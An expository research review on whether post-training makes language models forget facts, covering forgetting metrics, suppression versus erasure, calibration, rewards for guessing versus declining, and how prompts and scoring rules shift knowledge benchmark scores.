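Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After post-training, it gets 15 of those wrong but correctly answers 15 that it used to miss. Its score is still 60%, but it now fails a quarter of the questions it could answer before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that such changes don't cancel out for the user, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

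### Counting losses and gains separately

Harmon and colleagues put the same questions to a model before and after a stage of training. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in the average depends only on the difference between them:

accuracy after − accuracy before = BT − F

In the example above, F and BT are both 15%, so the average doesn't move.

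Lucky guesses complicate the count on multiple-choice tests. If a model guesses at random on two-option questions both before and after training, 25% of the questions will go from right to wrong by chance alone. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, it then gets (1 − a) / (k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result from F:

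F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

The correction for backward transfer is the same size.

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the formula with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Before training, the model got 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2%, so the formula puts corrected forgetting at 10% − 2% = 8%. Both the October 2025 version of the paper and the later ICLR conference version instead give "about 6%".

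The formula also seems to correct too little. It uses the error rate over the whole test, but a model that guessed an answer before training may well still not know it afterwards, and a new guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If a model scores 80% before and after training and its knowledge doesn't change, it doesn't know the answers to 26.7% of the questions. It guesses a quarter of those correctly the first time, then gets three-quarters of these correctly guessed questions wrong the second time, which produces raw forgetting of 5%. The formula removes only 1.3 percentage points, so the remaining 3.7% looks like real forgetting.

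Real models may be less erratic than this. Harmon and colleagues compared Intellect-2, a reasoning model, with the model it was trained from. They suspect that the training changed little, and they found corrected forgetting of 1.3% and backward transfer of 1.4%. The overall pattern was similar when they counted only changes that held across two separate runs. So differences of a few points may be noise, but larger ones probably aren't.

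### Results from nearly 30 pairs of models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on benchmarks that they divided into about 100 parts and grouped by subject. They call forgetting low below 10% and moderate between 10% and 20%. The table shows corrected forgetting and backward transfer after instruction tuning for three of the pairs.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, lost / gained (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, lost / gained (%) | Qwen2.5 32B, lost / gained (%) |
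|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) | 7.3 / 19.3 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| All categories | 10.8 / 11.4 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

Forgetting was low to moderate overall and highest in culture and knowledge, while the largest gains were in mathematics. About a fifth of Llama's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although its overall accuracy, corrected for guessing, only rose from 54.5% to 55.1%.

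The two worst categories, "Culture" and "Knowledge", are poor measures of whether tuned models lose facts, despite their names. "Culture" has only two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes some general-knowledge questions, but also counting the objects in a list and answering questions about a short story in the prompt. The liberal arts category uses MMLU exam questions in subjects such as history, law and geography, which depend more on stored facts. Losses and gains in that category are small and roughly balanced.

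The base and tuned models also got different prompts. Base models saw solved examples, while tuned models were told to think step by step and saw no examples. On MMLU, the base models answered without written reasoning. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from letting the tuned models work through the problem, and some of the losses elsewhere may come from the change of prompt.

Harmon and colleagues had a good reason to prompt the models differently. When they gave base models the chat-style prompt, many answers came out in the wrong form. A coding model might answer a question about a president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. Solved examples removed much of this apparent forgetting. Giving each model a prompt that suits it is a reasonable way to compare what users can get from the two, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the changed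 weights. They accept that what they count as forgetting may be a failure to elicit a fact the model still holds, and that the gains often reflect better elicitation.

Training a base model on written reasoning caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning did, but larger gains. Training an instruction-tuned model on only a small amount of reasoning data caused little forgetting and little gain, except for large gains on mathematics problems with free-form answers. Models trained on a narrow range of data, such as code alone, generally forgot more than models trained on a broad mixture.

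Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Those experiments held the starting model and the task fixed. Public models also differ in their base model, data and length of training, which could easily hide an effect of the method.

### An "instruction tax" on recall

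In most of Harmon and colleagues' tests, the model chooses an answer. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base and tuned models on facts the model must produce itself. They were entering a competition in which open models with up to 32 billion parameters fill in missing facts from their weights alone, without search or fine-tuning.

To choose a model, they asked several for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. They tried different wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers to each. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The accuracy in the table is the share of places for which the most frequent answer was correct, using each model's best wording. The ceiling is the share for which at least one sample was correct, with the tuned models answering through chat.

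| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion prompt | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The completion prompt leaves a sentence unfinished, for example "The area of X is", which suits a base model. The tuned version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.58 with this prompt and 0.59 through chat, so the chat format can't explain why it scored so far below the base model's 0.88. For Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size, the gap between the base and tuned models was only 0.08. Khalil and Mourad infer that the loss depends on the particular tuning run and is not inherent to instruction tuning.

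With 100 questions, the margin of error on a difference between two of these scores is roughly 0.13 either way. The gaps for the two Gemma 3 models are well outside that margin, but the gaps of 0.08 could be due to chance. Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they used for scoring, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. They acknowledge that this helps a model more if its results vary a lot between wordings. The only other relation they tested this way, the seating capacity of venues, was also numerical.

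The full competition covered six relations and 475 test questions. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 with completion prompts, and the tuned version scored 0.568 through chat. The two systems differ in their prompts and in how they combine sampled answers, as well as in their weights. When Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both versions of each model, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower for each of the two Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral-Nemo and no lower for Gemma 2 27B. Changing only the weights therefore produces about three-quarters of the original gap for Gemma 3 27B.

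The competition score also measures more than recall. Nearly 20% of the questions have no correct answer, for example because they ask where a living person died, and a model gets full marks on these for returning nothing. A tuned model that answered these questions anyway would lose points even if it recalled every fact.

The gap between the two full systems was largest for areas (0.203) and seating capacities (0.156), and almost absent for bordering countries (0.012). Both systems scored about 0.95 on borders, which left little room for a difference. But the pattern also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that obscure facts are much harder to recall even when a model has encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6%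 of the popular ones. If tuning makes all facts slightly harder to recall, those that were already difficult would be the first to disappear from a model's answers.

### Comparisons that favour tuned models

Other comparisons show no such loss overall. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of US population statistics, such as how rates of diabetes vary with age and income. They compared base and tuned versions of five models on 94 tasks, and each tuned version did as well as its base version or better overall. One of the five was Gemma 3 27B, which did much worse after tuning in Khalil and Mourad's test. Tuning lowered the score on a few individual tasks, including some for Gemma 3.

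This result doesn't refute the instruction tax. All the models did poorly, and on many tasks tuning raised the score from zero, which on this scale means no better than a trivial guess. The prompt format also suits tuned models, since it used direct questions with lettered options and no solved examples. Knowing roughly how common diabetes is in a group is different from recalling the area of one lake. Together, the two studies show that the same tuning can go with a higher score on one kind of knowledge and a lower score on another.

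Wei and colleagues' TriviaQA results and Alajrami and colleagues' MMLU results also showed little or no drop in performance, but both are averages and could hide losses on individual questions.

The prompt can determine whether the base or the tuned model scores higher. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pairs of models, giving each model 20 attempts at each problem. On school mathematics, the base version of Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by 32.7 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but by only 3.9 points (95.4% against 91.5%) when it contained eight. On a harder set of mathematics problems, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%. The base and tuned models also used different sampling methods, and the size of some gaps depended on the program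 that graded the answers. These tests cover mathematics and clinical calculation, so they provide little direct evidence about factual recall. But they show that results from one prompt are not enough to establish that tuning has removed an ability.

### Erasure or suppression

A model may stop producing a fact because the fact has been erased or because it has been suppressed. Erasure means that the weights no longer hold the fact in any form that a prompt could bring out, while suppression means that the weights still hold it but the model has become less likely to produce it.

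Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan make a case for suppression in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task it faces, and does not erase its abilities. A prompt rarely settles completely what kind of text should follow, so a model's answer depends both on which task the prompt suggests and on how well the model does that task:

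P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task), summed over the possible tasks

Suppose a base model treats "The area of X is" as a request for the exact figure 90% of the time and as a request for a rough estimate 10% of the time. It is right 80% of the time when it recalls the figure and 10% of the time when it estimates, so its overall accuracy is 73%. If fine-tuning makes the two interpretations equally likely, overall accuracy falls to 45%, even though the model is still right 80% of the time when it recalls the figure.

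Several earlier results fit this account. T0 scored higher when it was restricted to permitted answers, and *Beyond Reasoning* recovered facts that were absent from the training questions. Laubrock's post-trained models kept the information that distinguishes human texts from AI texts but got worse at using it.

Khalil and Mourad's results are harder to explain this way. Their full system put several solved examples before each question, five for areas, which should have made the task clear to either version of the model, but Gemma 3 still did worse with the tuned weights. Tuning may have made the figures themselves harder to recall, perhaps through the kind of interference between similar names that Kaplan and colleagues found, though that doesn't necessarily mean the figures were erased either.

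So suppression has better support in general, but nobody has shown which of the two accounts for the missing areas in Gemma 3.

### Why a missing answer proves little

Khalil and Mourad take the fall in Gemma 3 27B's ceiling, from 0.95 to 0.69, as a sign that the tuned model forgot facts, but they estimated the ceiling from only 8 to 12 samples per question. A correct answer with a probability of 5% will be absent from 12 samples 54% of the time, and from 8 samples 66% of the time. Even if all 12 samples are wrong, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a correct answer is below about 22%.

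A modest drop in the probability of a correct answer can therefore lower the ceiling. If tuning reduces that probability from 20% to 5%, the chance of seeing the answer in 12 samples falls from 93% to 46%. Tuning may also make a model's samples more alike, as RLHF did in experiments by Kirk and colleagues, so the same number of samples covers fewer of the answers the model could give. Ruling out a 1% or higher probability of a correct answer would take about 300 samples per question, all of them incorrect.

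Even far larger samples can miss a fact the model holds. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models. The questions asked for facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a musician's record label. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

The researchers then added the correct answer to the list by hand and scored every answer. One method used the probabilities the model gave each answer. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions, to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer was right. For each method, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. With two correct answers and three wrong ones, there are six pairs, so a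 method that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83.

By this measure, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's probabilities. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Some of these cases may be luck, especially where the model generated few different wrong answers. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. Still, the study shows that an answer's absence from even 1,000 samples is weak evidence that the model has lost it. It doesn't show that instruction tuning hid the facts, because all three models were instruction-tuned and the study didn't compare them with base models.

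### Experiments that could tell the two apart

A hint can help show whether a model still holds a fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. Any hint narrows the choice, so the test also tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were about equally probable beforehand. If only the correct first token reliably leads to a full and correct answer, the model probably holds the fact. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) similarly uses hints about a word's form to study words that a model fails to produce.

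To separate erasure from suppression after instruction tuning, an experiment would need to combine such methods in one comparison of a base model with its own tuned version:

1. Choose the best wording for each version on one set of facts, and test both versions on another.
2. Run the base model twice, to see how many answers change without any training.
3. Pick out the facts that the base model recalls reliably and the tuned version misses.
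4. Calculate the probability that each version gives to the correct answer, adding up its acceptable forms, instead of waiting for the answer to appear in a sample.
5. Try to bring the missing facts out of the tuned version with solved examples, the opening of a passage that contains the fact, and first-token hints.
6. Train the tuned version briefly on questions about other facts, then test the missing ones again.

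If a missing fact comes back reliably in either of the last two steps, tuning had suppressed it. The sixth step is especially informative because its extra training would not contain the missing facts and so could not teach them. *Beyond Reasoning* did something similar, but it started from tuned models and did not check which facts their base versions could recall.

If attempts to retrieve some facts keep failing, researchers can teach them to the tuned model again, alongside comparable facts that the base model never knew. If the model learns the missing facts faster than the new ones, that would suggest that some trace of them remained. Equal learning speed would be the best available evidence of erasure, although a trace too weak to speed up learning could remain.

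## Confidence, guessing and declining to answer

A model can also get no credit for a fact it has stored because it replies "I don't know" or hedges too heavily for the grader to accept the answer. Post-training changes how often this happens, so it can raise or lower a knowledge score without changing the stored facts.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of the 100 questions in a test. On the other 50, one model guesses and gets 5 right, while the other declines to answer.

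| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy (%) | Score with a point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| Declines | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If post-training turned the second model into the first, accuracy would rise by five points although the model had learned nothing, and the reverse change would look like forgetting. To decline at the right times, a model needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers study that signal as calibration.

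### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

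The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin m by the number of answers in it, n_m:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

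ECE doesn't measure knowledge. Some researchers calculate it over every option in a multiple-choice test, so a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero while knowing nothing. Calibration can also get worse while the answers stay the same. If a model is right 60% of the time and always gives its chosen option a probability of 60%, its ECE on those choices is zero. If training raises that probability to 95% on every question without changing the choices, the model is still right 60% of the time, but its ECE rises to 0.35.

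### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the version trained with RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Some individual scores changed more. The chemistry olympiad score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, though the SAT drop was only three questions out of 58. Although average accuracy barely changed, calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that post-training harms calibration.

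Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, describe two other influential studies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and measured the probability the model gave to "true". This was one of several studies that found base models generally well calibrated and post-trained models less so. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that asking tuned models to state their confidence was a partial remedy, because the stated figures matched accuracy better than the models' own probabilities did.

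Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU to see whether the first finding holds for newer models. They tested the tuned versions both with the plain prompt used for the base models and in the chat format that users normally see. ECE here covers the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned, chat (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat |
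|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration got worse in all six models, mostly because of the changed weights. With the plain prompt, tuning raised expected calibration error by an average of 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because most of the accuracy figures correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which suggests a sample small enough that a difference of a few points could be chance.

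Asking for a stated percentage didn't solve the problem. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the tuned versions in chat. This is a harsh test, because the researchers asked separately about each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.65, so the tuned models probably expressed high confidence in almost every option. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, but it shows that stated confidence can be a poor guide.

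Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when they presented an answer as its own reply than when the same answer came from the user. The weights were identical in both cases, so a confidence score, like a knowledge score, depends on the prompt.

### What the reward does to confidence

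RLHF may encourage overconfidence because some reward models prefer confident responses whether or not they are right. The developers of two modified forms of PPO, described in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), corrected the reward for this bias. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3 8B had these results when it answered directly:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
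|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4 | 0.17 |
| PPO with corrected reward model | 77.1 | 0.12 |
| PPO with corrected reward calculation | 77.0 | 0.05 |

Ordinary PPO slightly improved calibration here but slightly worsened it for Mistral-7B on the same test (0.16 to 0.18). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does, and the choice of reward mattered more than the switch from SFT to PPO. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics. RLHF raised the model's calibration error from 43% to 51%, whereas PPO with a reward based on the model's own feedback lowered it to 42%.

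A base model's better calibration is also of limited use for judging its tuned version. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence scores from the base versions of five Qwen3 models. On all five datasets, these scores did worse than checking how often a model's repeated answers agreed.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and testing reward it. In their account, a model will make some false statements in pretraining because it can't distinguish them from true ones. These errors persist through later training because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

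If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns p points on average under plain accuracy, while declining earns nothing. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. If each error costs c points, the average becomes p − c(1 − p), and answering is worthwhile only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%. In the example of the two models, guesses were right 10% of the time, so the model that declined would have scored higher under any penalty above one-ninth of a point.

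A scoring rule affects a model only if developers use it to train models or to choose between them. Correctness rewards train models directly on accuracy. With a reward like the one in *Beyond Reasoning*, a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so GRPO reinforces a lucky guess over a refusal. This training makes refusals less likely, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from declining less often, and researchers can't tell how much unless they count refusals separately.

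Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how existing benchmarks score uncertainty, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the main leaderboards unchanged. Partial credit for uncertainty isn't always enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites WildBench, which grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. WildBench gives some credit for uncertainty, but "I don't know" can still score lower than an answer with minor false statements.

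### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors but not refusals. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 open-ended questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means the model gave as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

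The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In the example above, the guessing model's rate is 45/45, or 100%, and the declining model's is 0%.

The table combines that page with two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two figures in the row. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

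| Model and effort setting | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | – | 59 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | about 57 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4 | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, but Opus answers about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, while Argon answers 48% correctly and only 2% incorrectly. A user might prefer Opus if they can check the answers and Argon otherwise.

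A model can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. Claude Fable 5.2 answers only about 12% of all questions incorrectly, but its rate is high because there are so few questions it doesn't answer correctly. Models that know little can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Calling this rate the share of questions "guessed" is convenient but not quite accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, since a model may repeat a common misconception with high confidence. Other tests also define hallucination rate differently. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by the number of questions attempted, which would give the guessing model in the example a rate of 45% instead of 100%.

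The differences between these models can't be attributed to one training method, because the models come from different companies and differ in their pretraining as well as their post-training. The rate also depends on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high effort, but Artificial Analysis lists 4% at medium effort. The choice of questions also affects the rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the previous version of the test, compared with 4% on the current one, whereas GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed (51% and 50%). When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, they found that general ability didn't reliably predict performance on it. Some models with strong overall results did poorly because they guessed so often.

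All the models had some encouragement to decline. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the original version of the test. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. High rates on that version therefore weren't simply the result of models following an instruction to answer everything.

Leaderboards have begun to score whether models decline to answer or guess. In version 5 of its main index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Of these 15 points, the declining model in the example would earn 10 and the guessing model 5.5. But a model that had learned none of the facts and declined every question would earn 5, almost as many as the guessing model, which had learned 50 of them.

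### Training a model to decline

Developers can reward a model more for declining to answer than for a wrong answer, but less than for a right one. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns *a*, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds *a*. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 40% on each of another 30 and 10% on each of the last 30. The table shows its average results under that policy.

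| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 32 |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 prevents 45 errors but also withholds 15 correct answers. The change works this well only if the model can distinguish the three groups. An overconfident model that treated the middle group as 80% certain would keep answering those questions and get most of them wrong.

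*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewarding "I don't know" answers during reinforcement learning, using several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, and changing the size of the reward directly controlled this trade-off. Fine-tuning a model on examples of declining before reinforcement learning could also help it recognise when to decline, but this required care.

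Supervised fine-tuning can have the same drawback. For example, the model that Becker and colleagues trained only on known claims declined many biographies and gave fewer supported claims overall. InstructGPT's excessive hedging on TruthfulQA is a milder example.

An instruction can make a model withhold answers without changing its weights. In a 50-question test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to decline when they lacked good evidence eliminated false answers. It also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered, though in a test this small that is at most five questions.

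An evaluator can test whether a tuned model declines questions it could answer correctly by asking for its best guess on each one. If the declining model in the first example got about 5 of its 50 right, as the guessing model did, there would be little or no hidden knowledge behind its refusals. If it got 20 right, plain accuracy would have greatly understated what it could recall.

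## How prompts and scoring rules change knowledge scores

Asking a model for its best guess can raise its score without changing its weights. So can many other choices about how to ask questions and mark answers, some of which move scores by tens of points. These choices also affect base and tuned models differently, so they can make tuning appear to change a model's knowledge when it hasn't, or hide a change that did occur.

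### One question, four procedures

*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, includes the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, so the answer is Volvo Buses, or simply Volvo, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. An evaluator could ask a model this question in at least four ways.

| Procedure | How the evaluator gets an answer | What the model needs besides the fact |
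|---|---|---|
| Ranking full answers | Calculates the probability of "BMW", "Volvo Buses" and other candidates after the question, and takes the highest | A tendency to word the answer as the evaluator does |
| Choosing a letter | Lists the candidates as A to D, and takes the most probable letter or the letter the model writes | The ability to connect an answer with its letter |
| Writing a free answer | Lets the model reply, and has a program or another model compare the reply with the right answer | Recall without a list to choose from, and wording the grader accepts |
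| Reasoning first | Lets the model write out its thoughts before a final answer | Reasoning that helps, and a final answer within the length limit |

Ranking full answers suits base models because it relies on predicting text, which they learned in pretraining. Choosing a letter is harder for them unless the prompt contains solved examples or their pretraining included many exam questions. Base models can also write free answers if solved examples show them where to stop. Tuned models usually don't need examples for this, but they may add explanations that prevent a strict scoring program from matching their answer to the correct one. Reasoning before answering suits tuned models best, especially those trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

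### Probability split among wordings

Ranking full answers has a weakness, because a model spreads its probability over every possible text, not only the candidates. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model would more naturally write "bathtub", which isn't on the list and can take probability away from "whirlpool bath".

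Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 50%, "a bathtub" 20%, "puddle" 2% and "whirlpool bath" 0.5%. It puts over 70% of its probability on the right idea, but when the evaluator compares only the listed options, "puddle" scores four times as high as "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues report a similar effect with GPT-3, which ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." when asked for the most populous nation in North America.

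They correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:".

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

If "puddle" has a probability of 0.1% after the neutral prompt and "whirlpool bath" 0.001%, their scores are 20 and 500, so the right option, "whirlpool bath", ranks first. The table compares this rule with two others for the largest GPT-3 model, with no solved examples in the prompt. The middle column uses the average log-probability per token, which avoids penalising long answers.

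| Test | Raw probability (%) | Average per token (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Each row uses the same weights and questions, but the score changes by up to 25 points. No scoring rule is best on all four tests, so an evaluator can't pick one and assume it measures the model's knowledge.

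Wei and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested FLAN on questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 35%, "yes" 25%, "it is" 20% and "correct" 15%. The three ways of agreeing total 60%, but an evaluator that compares only "yes" and "no" will record "no". Wei and colleagues therefore ended these prompts with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. This reduces the split in probability between different wordings of the same answer, but it also makes the score depend on how well the model chooses from a list, a task that was common in FLAN's training.

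### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the program that ran the test. Three programs were in common use, all with the same questions and five solved examples in the prompt. They gave these scores:

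| Model | Most probable of the four letters (%) | Letter the model writes (%) | Most probable full answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The first program, from the developers of MMLU, counts an answer as correct if the right letter is more probable than the other three, even if the model would have written something else. The second, from Stanford, would mark the answer wrong in that case. In practice the two agree closely, probably because the solved examples lead the models to reply with a letter. The third, which the leaderboard used, calculates the probability of the letter together with the full text of the answer. LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower with this program and falls behind Falcon-40B.

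The two weakest models in the table score higher under the third program. GPT-NeoX-20B scores about the same as random guessing when scored on answer letters, but eight points above that when scored on full answers. It probably had some relevant knowledge that it couldn't express by choosing a letter, although some correct answers may have scored well because they were more natural text. The prompts also differed by a few words, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

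Hugging Face considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average score, to bring out as much ability as possible, but worried that limiting the output to four letters might help weak models too much. The maintainers of the third program later changed it to match the first.

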